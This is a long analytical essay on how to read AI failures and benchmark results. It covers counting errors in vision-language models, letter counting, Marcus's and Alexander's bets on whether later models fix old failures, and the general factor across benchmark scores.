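If $p$ is 1%, this person counts 10 objects correctly 90% of the time, 50 objects 61% of the time and 200 objects 13% of the time. The person uses the same rule each time, so a falling score alone doesn't show that a system lacks the rule.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that people who compare humans with machines should distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion, when poor eyesight, lack of time or an awkward way of answering may get in the way. Linguists and child psychologists have long used this distinction, because a toddler who can't pronounce a word may still understand it.

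In the Müller-Lyer visual illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. People also misjudge number. When a board holds equal numbers of black and white marbles, with one colour in a single block in the middle and the other in small groups round the edge, people tend to think the middle colour has more. Nobody concludes from these mistakes that adults can't measure or count. When an adversarial image makes a network call a panda a gibbon, the error may likewise reveal a quirk of the network's vision more than a gap in its knowledge.

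A fair comparison puts the person and the machine under similar limits. Someone who sees a group of dots for a fraction of a second can give the exact number if there are no more than about four, but has to estimate larger groups. That person may be a better match for a model that has to answer at once than someone who has time to point at each dot.

An optimist could also misuse the distinction by blaming every error on performance. Anyone who does so ought to name the obstacle and show that the error goes away without it. The distinction also applies to successes. The network that told stars from moons by their position in the picture performed perfectly but lacked the competence its score suggested.

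The pattern of mistakes can help to tell a slip from a missing rule. If each object carries the same small risk of a slip, exact accuracy falls gradually and the wrong answers stay close. If that risk is 1%, the average miss never exceeds about 1% of the total. Several openly available models did worse than this in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025). Their relative error was mostly below 10% for fewer than ten objects, but grew quickly beyond 30. The researchers compare this with human limits, and people do lose track more often when there are many objects, so the result isn't conclusive. A sudden break at the largest number in the training data would be much harder to explain as slips.

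### Stones on a Go board

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a break. The researchers, at ETH Zürich, built a small model from scratch so that they could control everything it learned. Its task was to count the black stones in pictures of a Go board, which has 361 points. The number of white stones varied, so the model could not rely on how full the board looked.

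The model first learned to count how often a given character appeared in a string of text, up to 99 times. It then learned to count black stones in pictures of boards, but only up to 49, while it kept practising on text. It could therefore produce the answers 50 to 99, but had never practised giving them for pictures. A person in this position would keep counting past 49 stones.

The model was right on 100% of boards with up to 49 stones and on 0% from 50 onwards. When it was wrong, it mostly answered 49, a small number such as 5 or 6, or nothing at all, rather than narrowly missing the right count. Its counting in text was perfect up to 99 and then collapsed too.

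To find out where the process broke down, Pang and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal signals to see what information they carry. For each point on the board, the part of the model that processes images produces a list of numbers, $z_i$. The probe uses this list to decide whether the point holds a black stone, with $f(z_i)=1$ for yes and 0 for no. Adding up the answers gives what Pang and colleagues call the hidden number:

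$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i).$$

The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, yet it recovered the true number on boards with up to 120. On a board with 75 stones, for instance, the hidden number $N_H$ would be 75 while the model answered 49. The whole error of 26 therefore arises after the model has detected the stones.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Pang and colleagues hid some of the detected stones from later parts of the model, on boards with no more than 49 stones. When they hid up to three, the answer almost always dropped by exactly that number. When they hid five, it did so about three quarters of the time. Within the range it had practised, then, the model based its answer on the signals the probe had found.

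In another test, a version of the model received a board and a string of characters, and had to say whether the number of stones matched the number of characters. Its practice boards again stopped at 49. On boards with 50 to 99 stones it was right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, although it could not name a single one of those quantities. Above 100 it was guessing. (The paper's introduction mentions success with 110 stones, but its results don't support that.)

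Pang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the stones and has some information about how many there are, but can't turn this into a number word it has never used for a picture. They also found that in about 74% of examples, the network components that mattered for stones had no overlap with those that mattered for characters.

The claim that the model has a sense of the total goes a little beyond the probe's evidence. The probe finds stones one at a time, and the researchers added them up, but the dispute is over whether the model does that adding itself. Someone could also get a total by counting the stones in a photograph, which has no sense of the total. The matching test is better evidence because the model itself had to use the quantity, but 70% is a modest score, and a rough estimate might be enough to reach it.

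Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on boards of 6 by 6 points with up to 20 black stones, and asked it to reason step by step. Its accuracy dropped once there were more than five stones and was close to zero by 15. The probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and the signal stayed almost intact through the first 40 layers of the model's language part, fading slightly in the last 20 or so. When the model counted characters in text, it was often off by exactly one, but its errors with stones were scattered widely, as estimates would be. Qwen3-VL's training data almost certainly included pictures of eight or ten things, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation.

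The study gives sceptics their best evidence on counting. A small model that had mastered numbers up to 99 in text didn't apply them to stones, and even in text it failed beyond the range it had practised. Its accuracy fell from 100% at 49 to 0% at 50, which carelessness doesn't explain.

To optimists, this fault looks repairable, because if a model detects the stones correctly and goes wrong only late in its processing, there may be little to fix. Alghisi and colleagues had reached a similar diagnosis in 2025. They tested seven models, which had trouble even with numbers up to nine, and traced the errors mainly to the last layer, which converts internal signals into words. Retraining only that layer raised accuracy by up to 21% on artificial pictures.

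But retraining on more examples might only raise the number at which the model starts to miscount, in which case the sceptics' point would still hold. Pang and colleagues think more data won't be enough and models need a built-in way to share numbers between pictures and text. Their evidence comes from a toy model and one commercial model, which is thin support for such a general claim.

### The letters in "strawberry"

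Letter counting is a better-known failure with an at least partly different cause. The word "strawberry" contains three r's, but most language models gave the answer as two, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). People who saw this on social media could reasonably wonder how such a system could be trusted with anything harder.

The usual explanation is that the models never receive the letters. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens (sequences of letters that often occur together) and replaces each token with a number. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o used the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry" for "strawberry". To count the r's, the model must have learned that the number for "raw" stands for a token with one r and the number for "berry"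 for a token with two. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that without this knowledge even a perfect counter would get the wrong answer.

People have a similar weakness. In an old puzzle, the reader counts the Fs in a sentence that contains the word "of" three times. Many people miss all three, because practised readers take in short, common words whole. They can spell "of", and they easily find the Fs they missed once they check letter by letter.

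The same remedy worked for the models. The *Primer* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o got "strawberry" right if the user first asked them to list the letters and then to count the r's in the list. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, got it right without help, though it took about 22 seconds. The error disappeared when the obstacle was removed, which is the kind of evidence that someone who blames performance ought to provide.

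Tokens probably don't fully explain the miscounts, though. In an experiment in *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), researchers forced the tokenizer to split words into single letters. The models still failed, and the researchers rejected the token explanation. That may go too far, because a model trained on very few words split this way could do badly for that reason alone. *CharBench* (2025), a larger set of letter tasks, found that counting accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), GPT-4o miscounted the r's in about 15% of 7,790 words, so it was right on most words despite the tokens. Most likely, tokens make the letters hard to identify, and the models were also unreliable at counting them.

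The cause of a miscount matters to a forecaster. A colour-blind man who miscounts red berries among green leaves has a real limitation, but his mistake isn't evidence that he is bad at arithmetic. To the extent that tokens cause the strawberry mistake, it is similar, and is much weaker evidence of a missing rule than the break at 50 stones.

### How well do models count in 2026?

In October 2026 Jia and colleagues reported how well nine models counted black dots and objects in photographs. For the dots, they measured the highest count up to which a model was exactly right at least 80% of the time. They also gave the models simple tools for drawing numbered tags on a picture, zooming in, greying out objects and adding a grid. None of these tools recognises objects, so the model still has to find them itself. The table shows seven of the nine models, and its photograph columns give the share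 of exact answers.

| Model | Dots counted (80% exact) | 2–10 objects, no tools | 2–10 objects, with tags | 8–80 objects, no tools | 8–80 objects, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 87% | 52% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 90% | 51% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 82% | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 66% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66% | 79% | 25% | 32% |
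| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 68% | 14% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 76% | 22% | 19% |

Some of the dot figures are rough, and the one for Claude Sonnet 5 could plausibly be anything from 6 to 50. Jia and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so the best models of autumn 2026 may do better than these.

The sceptic's claim that AI systems fail at larger numbers now holds for some models at seven dots and for others only beyond 150. A model that counts 150 dots exactly right 80% of the time would slip about once in 670 dots, which is better than many people would manage. Photographs remain much harder. When the better models marked the objects in crowded photographs, they mostly erred by leaving some out and rarely marked one twice.

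Gemini 3.7 Flash also behaves like a system that counts. When Jia and colleagues secretly removed one of its tags, it detected and replaced the missing tag in 84% of cases, and its final answer usually matched the number of tags on the picture. It reached the same total about as often when asked to go through the dots in the opposite order as when it repeated the count in the same order. Order did matter for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which got the same total on 65% of pictures when it repeated the count in the same order but on only 44% when it reversed it.

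Even Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't always use the routine. In 30 written-out answers for pictures with 80 or more dots, it tallied the dots row by row six times and was right every time. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates, and only eight totals were right. This fits Firestone's distinction well, because the model can follow a reliable procedure for large numbers but often uses a quicker, less accurate one.

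The tools helped less than one might expect. On photographs with few objects, tagging alone improved only Qwen3-VL-32B by more than chance could easily explain, and the full set of tools did so only for Qwen3-VL-32B and Grok 4.5. On the dots, tagging cut GPT-5 mini's exact score from 48% to 18%. Its tags landed about 25 times as far from their targets as Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and it left most objects untagged. The main problem for a model that tags this poorly is evidently not the lack of a way to mark objects.

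More time to reason helps some models count. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026), a test with 20 kinds of counting question published in July, found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored 11 to 15 points higher with extended reasoning than without. Jia and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 23% to 41% on crowded photographs. But it lowered the small Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 52% to 22% on dots, whereas most people who can count don't get worse when they take more time.

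*HoloCount* also contains direct evidence of pattern matching. Some of its pictures contradict common knowledge, such as one of a lobster with a single claw. A model that relies on what it has learned about lobsters will answer two. Several families of older models answered 20% to 40% of the questions about such pictures correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 74% right. Pattern matching thus explains some of the errors, and more in some models than in others.

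On pictures crowded with symbols, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number 49% of the time and came within 5% of it 79% of the time, far ahead of most other models. But when asked about something that wasn't in the picture, it correctly answered zero only 55% of the time, the lowest score of any model in the test. The small Qwen3-VL-8B answered 96% of those questions correctly but never gave the exact number for a crowded picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale of intelligence seems to hold even within counting.

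General models can also beat a program built for counting. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (September 2026) reports that, on a set of photographs, counts were off by an average of 4.4 objects for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.6 for GPT-5.4, compared with 16.7 for CountGD++, a specialist counter. These averages seem to include a few enormous mistakes, judging by another measure in the same comparison that gives large errors more weight.

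### Two questions about the same mistake

The psychologist Steven Pinker separated two questions in a 2022 debate about GPT-3, an early language model. Cognitive scientists want to know whether the human mind works the way the model does, and engineers want to know whether making such models larger will produce better AI. He thought the questions were related, because a model that fails at something people find easy may lack a mechanism that people have. But a machine can do a job without doing it the way people do, just as an aeroplane flies differently from a bird.

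Miscounts are good evidence on Pinker's question about the mind. A person who can count characters to 99 and stones to 49 can also count a fiftieth stone, so the small ETH model hadn't learned to count as people do. The evidence is weaker for most of the other models, and Gemini 3.7 Flash passes several of the tests that psychologists use on children.

Whether a model can do a job depends on what help is available and how much accuracy the job needs. Jia and colleagues did not let the models write code, but many current models can write the few lines of ordinary image-processing code needed to count separate black dots on a white page exactly. Such a model would get the right answer without anything like a human sense of number. Photographs are harder, because the code would first have to find the objects. A farmer estimating the number of apples on a tree could accept an error of 5%, but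 a pharmacist who has to put exactly 28 tablets in a box could not.

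## Do the failures disappear in later systems?

Language models got better at counting letters within months, once developers trained them to reason before answering. Optimists expect most simple failures to disappear in the same way, while sceptics expect new ones to replace them. Gary Marcus has published lists of such failures since 2020, and other people have retried them on later models, so both expectations can be checked.

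### Marcus's lists

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continued whatever text a user typed. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in January 2020, Marcus praised its fluent grammar and its ability to stick to a topic, but found that it could not follow simple events. When his prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of whether a system could learn to understand language from data alone, with almost nothing built in. He concluded that it had failed despite huge amounts of data and money, and called this "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

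GPT-3 followed later that year, with 175 billion adjustable settings compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, presented six of its failures in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it had learned which words tend to follow which, but not that grape juice is a drink. They acknowledged that GPT-3 got the right answer when a longer prompt offered a choice between a safe and a dangerous mixture. But they complained that a user couldn't know in advance which wording would work.

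In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried nine of the GPT-2 prompts and all six GPT-3 prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, he counted five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts as right, depending on how strict the grading was, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 prompts.

| Situation in the prompt | Original answer | Newer GPT-3 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Four plates with one cookie on each | GPT-2: 24 cookies | 4 cookies |
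| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's: where are they? | GPT-3: "I have a lot of clothes." | At the dry cleaner's |
| A dining table wider than the doorway | GPT-3: cut the door in half and remove the top half | Take the legs off the table |
| Janet wants to buy Jack a top, but he has one | GPT-3: "He will get a top." | "He will like a bottom." |

The last prompt comes from a 1972 doctoral thesis. Its natural continuation is that Jack will make Janet take the top back. In 2023 another tester gave all 15 prompts to GPT-4 and judged every answer correct.

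Something similar happened in February 2025, except that the better model was already available to paying users. Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of every American state with its population, area and median household income, and it left out several states. A paying user made the same request to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and got all 50. That user thought the figures probably still contained mistakes, so the check showed only that the errors Marcus had found were gone. Marcus's result fairly described what people got for free, but it was a poor guide to what AI could do at the time.

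### What did Alexander and Marcus predict?

Alexander saw a cycle in these episodes. A company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander expected the next models to fix the current failures too. He argued that failures which soon went away were poor evidence of a permanent limit, but added that Marcus might still be right about the need for a scientific revolution. An improved version of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might stop saying hello in the middle of a conversation and still have nothing like human intelligence.

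In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change" because he thought they still lacked an internal model of how the world works. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find such failures.

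They were predicting different quantities. Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the kind of prompts a critic writes, and the critic tries $n$ of them in a day. Then

$$\text{share of an old list solved} \approx 1-p, \qquad \text{new failures found} \approx np .$$

If the critic tries 200 prompts in a day and $p$, the chance that the model fails a prompt, falls from 30% to 3%, the model goes from solving about 70% of an old list to solving 97%. The critic still finds about six failures, down from about 60. Even when $p$ is 1%, the chance of finding at least one failure in a day is about 87%. Alexander was predicting how much of the old list later models would solve, while Marcus was predicting that a critic would still find failures. Marcus even allowed that he might find "fewer absolute howlers per attempt", which means that $p$ would fall.

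They did disagree about what it would take to reach human-level AI. Alexander gave a 40% chance that it would arrive without another paradigm shift, apart from necessary additions such as sensors and the ability to handle longer inputs. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, gave a 90% chance that a shift was needed. He also gave an 80% chance that symbol manipulation was needed, meaning explicit rules and stored facts of the kind ordinary computer programs use, while Alexander's forecasts implied 34%. Marcus accepted bets on both questions, but no list of failures can settle them, because the answers depend on how somebody eventually builds human-level AI.

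Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, and added that even if it did, this wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence. The later results went against his doubt, at least for the published examples, but they don't affect his point about general intelligence.

### Retesting only the failures

Alexander had retried only prompts that an earlier model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022) made this objection in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* and reran their whole 2020 collection on the newer version. Successes rose only from 45% to 50%, and some answers got worse. Asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

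Chance makes the problem worse. A model that answers each of 100 prompts correctly half the time will get about 50 wrong on the first run. If someone collects those 50 and runs them again on the same model, it will get about 25 right. The score on the collection rises from 0% to about 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

GPT-3's answers did vary in this way. Marcus and Davis ran most of their 2020 prompts at two settings, which differed in how much randomness they allowed. Their full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, shows that at the second setting GPT-3 sensibly proposed taking the dining table apart. At one setting, it also gave a sensible answer to another of the six published failures, about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 could therefore sometimes handle at least two of Alexander's six prompts.

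But the rise from 45% to 50% is also weak evidence. On 80 prompts, five percentage points is only four answers, which could easily be luck. The grading was strict too. One GPT-3 answer about how to eat soup was to ask a waiter for a spoon, or failing that a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus marked it as a failure because of the fork.

Besides, Marcus and Davis had written in 2020 that the totals were "essentially meaningless" and had discouraged anyone from using the collection to measure progress. They designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it handled well without recording how many. Their 45% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 succeeded on prompts in general, and they were right the first time to warn against comparing later models with it.

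### The bet about pictures

Alexander also made a bet about image generators, with terms fixed in advance. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 could draw most of the things in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor, a reader, thought getting such descriptions right required an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander expected ordinary progress to solve it.

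They agreed on five prompts, each with a style and a scene:

- stained glass: in a library, a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder
- oil painting: inside a factory, a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: out in space, an astronaut holds a fox that has lipstick on
- pixel art: a farmer holds a red basketball inside a cathedral

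On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any dispute.

Three months later Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, asked its staff to judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, the farmer was hard to recognise as one, and most of the basketballs weren't red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

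| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| Autumn 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed he had won |

*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, by Surge AI's head, Chen (2024), describes a sensible way of handling close calls. Chen asked people who hadn't seen the prompt to describe two of the astronaut pictures. In one, they saw a fox in lipstick floating near an astronaut who wasn't holding it. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but one person saw a cherry in its mouth and another saw its tongue sticking out.

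Alexander (2025) reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Soon after agreeing to the test, Vitor realised that allowing ten attempts made it easier. DALL·E 3 passed the farmer prompt with only two good pictures out of ten. A model that draws a scene correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but it will disappoint most people who ask for a single picture. GPT-4o passed without needing ten attempts.

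Vitor lost the bet, but that doesn't settle his argument about world models. GPT-4o may have an internal model of how objects fit together, or these five pictures may not have required one. Alexander also wrote a harder prompt that combined the fox, lipstick, basketball, raven and key with a newspaper headline, and GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right.

### Old lists and fresh lists

The old list of failures ran out, and Alexander's harder prompt started a new one the same day. An invented example shows what each kind of list can reveal. A critic collects 20 tasks that Model 1 fails, and other people retry them on Models 2 and 3. The critic also collects 20 new tasks that each new model fails when it appears. The last two rows of the table show two possible results on a random sample of ordinary tasks.

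| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, solved | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Fresh list, solved | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Random sample, case A | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Random sample, case B | 60% | 62% | 63% |

An optimist who follows the original list sees a model go from hopeless to nearly perfect. But Model 1 scores zero only because the critic left out everything it could do, and in case B the developers may have fixed little beyond the kinds of error that the critic publicised. A sceptic who follows the fresh lists sees no progress, but would see none in any model that still makes 20 mistakes somewhere, because the critic lists only tasks that the model fails.

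The first two rows are the same in both cases, so neither list can show whether case A or case B is true. The random sample can, because ordinary failures have fallen from 40% of tasks to 5% in case A but have hardly changed in case B.

Critics could supply some of this information by recording how many tasks they tried. If they draw the tasks from the same ordinary work, finding 20 failures takes about 50 attempts with Model 1. With Model 3 it takes about 400 attempts in case A but only 54 in case B. Davis (2022) did a little of this in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He called his new examples "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioned that he had left out about ten right answers to prompts built on one of the stories.

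A random sample also has limits. Somebody has to decide what counts as an ordinary task, and a sample of 1,000 will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. A critic who searches for failures may find it, which matters if the failure is a fatal dose of medicine.

### Did the models just learn the answers?

Marcus suspected that published failures found their way into the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a change in GPT-3's answers that looked suspicious. When a user asked it to explain absurd statistical connections with Donald Trump's tweets, it invented explanations involving North Korea and the price of corn. Later, it gave the same sensible reply to the question every time: "There is no known reason for this correlation."

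Identical replies could mean that somebody had written a correction. But Davis and Marcus noticed that the 2022 version of GPT-3 varied its answers much less in general, so a change in training could also explain the identical replies. Copying the critics' articles from the web wouldn't obviously help a model, because those articles mostly quote the wrong answers.

A direct check is to change the question while keeping the skill it requires. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts and saw no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports a trial in which GPT-3 had to answer as the physicist Stephen Hawking. When the cookie question was changed to two plates, the model replied, "Two, of course." These trials were few and informal, but researchers have since done the same on a larger scale.

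In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more, while the leading models lost little. Memorisation had therefore inflated some scores, but it couldn't explain most of the best models' success.

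For a harder test, *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of the most difficult problems from a well-known set of competition mathematics and created two new versions of each. The simple version could still be solved by the original method, while the hard version changed the wording slightly but made that method fail. The strongest models did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals. On the hard versions, OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Part of the drop may have occurred because the hard versions were more difficult for anyone, but the researchers also found models applying the original method without checking whether it still worked.

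Both sides can use this result. The models could handle simple changes to the problems, so they had learned methods and not just stored the answers. But they sometimes used a method because the question looked familiar, which is close to what Marcus said GPT-3 did with the cranberry juice. Neither study covered the strongest models of 2026, so the size of the drop may well be different now.

### Was it size that fixed them?

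Alexander called his essay *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, and he expected a future DALL·E to succeed by being "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". There is much better evidence that later systems fix old failures than that size is the reason. OpenAI had trained the newer GPT-3 he tested to follow instructions, using examples and ratings from people. It had reported that human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. DALL·E 3 failed the picture test. GPT-4o passed it, but it produces images by a different method from DALL·E 2. Much of o1's improvement came from extra training in reasoning and from the time it spent on each answer.

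In 2025, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling up training data alone would not fix false statements and bad reasoning, and that this still seemed true. He also repeated that well-known examples, which companies can train on, are a poor test of broad ability. GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results didn't change his mind in 2026.

This position is more defensible than his conclusion from GPT-2 that researchers should try other approaches, because the models that later solved his examples were still large neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. But it is harder to test. In 2022 he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was "just like GPT-3", only bigger, could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh. Companies have added so many other methods since GPT-3 that nobody is likely to build the model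 he described. He and Alexander could watch the same system pass the film test and still disagree about whether building it had required a paradigm shift.

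## Do gains on one benchmark come with gains elsewhere?

Hardly anyone has a random sample of ordinary tasks on which to compare models, but researchers have thousands of benchmark scores, which they can use to check whether models that do better on one test also do better on others. The more closely scores rise together, the more we can infer from a record score in mathematics about a model's ability in law and programming, and the more justified optimists' excitement is.

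### One number for a whole table

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, explained why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The statistical version of this idea, the general factor, is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. An invented table of six AI models shows how it works.

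| Model | Released | Law | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| C | 2023 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 23 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 73 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 73 |
| F | 2026 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 73 |

Anyone who knows a model's average can guess each of its scores to within seven points. Across the six models, any two of the tests have a correlation of 0.95. When every pair among $k$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the general factor's share of the variation is

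$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k},$$

which comes to about 97% here.

Without the 2023 models, D is the best of the remaining three at law, but E beats it at programming and F beats it at mathematics. All three have the same average, so the general factor explains none of the differences between them, and the 97% comes entirely from the gap between the two generations. A forecaster who hears that D has set a record in law can safely expect it to program better than A, B and C, but not better than E.

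### How strong is the factor in real models?

Among people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. It accounts for more among language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reported 66% for 591 models and 12 tests, which ranged from arithmetic to school history. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reported nearly 80% for models that had received only basic training.

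Studies from 2026 also find that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The share is 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and 90% for a handful of well-known benchmarks in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered the widest collection of published scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible scores exist, so they looked for smaller groups of models that had all been tested on the same benchmarks. In those groups, one dimension accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation.

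Two analyses found a weaker main dimension. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded that three factors described their data better than one: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the main dimension explains about half of the variation in scores.

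| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |

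These percentages are less comparable than they look, because they depend on the number of tests and the statistical method. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.5 gives a share of about 63% with four tests but only 51% with forty, so using fewer tests makes the general factor look stronger. Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides the variation among several overlapping factors. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so a single dimension could have accounted for at least 58% of the variation. Their three factors and the single factor in the other studies are therefore partly different ways of describing the same pattern.

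A practical way to test a general factor is to use it to predict scores that nobody has seen yet. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only five of its scores and data from before its release to predict the rest of its scores. Half of the predictions were within 4.83 points. Ruan and colleagues used easier tests to predict results on harder ones. Using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks that take many steps.

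This is the optimists' best evidence in the dispute over benchmarks. Someone who knows a few of a model's scores knows a good deal about the others. It also fits Recht and colleagues' finding that models kept their order when they rebuilt ImageNet's test set. But half of the predictions missed by more than 4.83 points, and a few missed by a lot. Anyone who guessed Inkling 2 Small's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from its results on the older puzzles would also miss by a lot.

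### How much of it is size and age?

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate strongly just because the sample includes both very old and very new models. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary very well among people aged 3 to 20, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

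Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines 19 language and reasoning tasks whose scores have an average correlation of 0.64. Once the analysis removes the part of each score that a model's size would predict, the average falls to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

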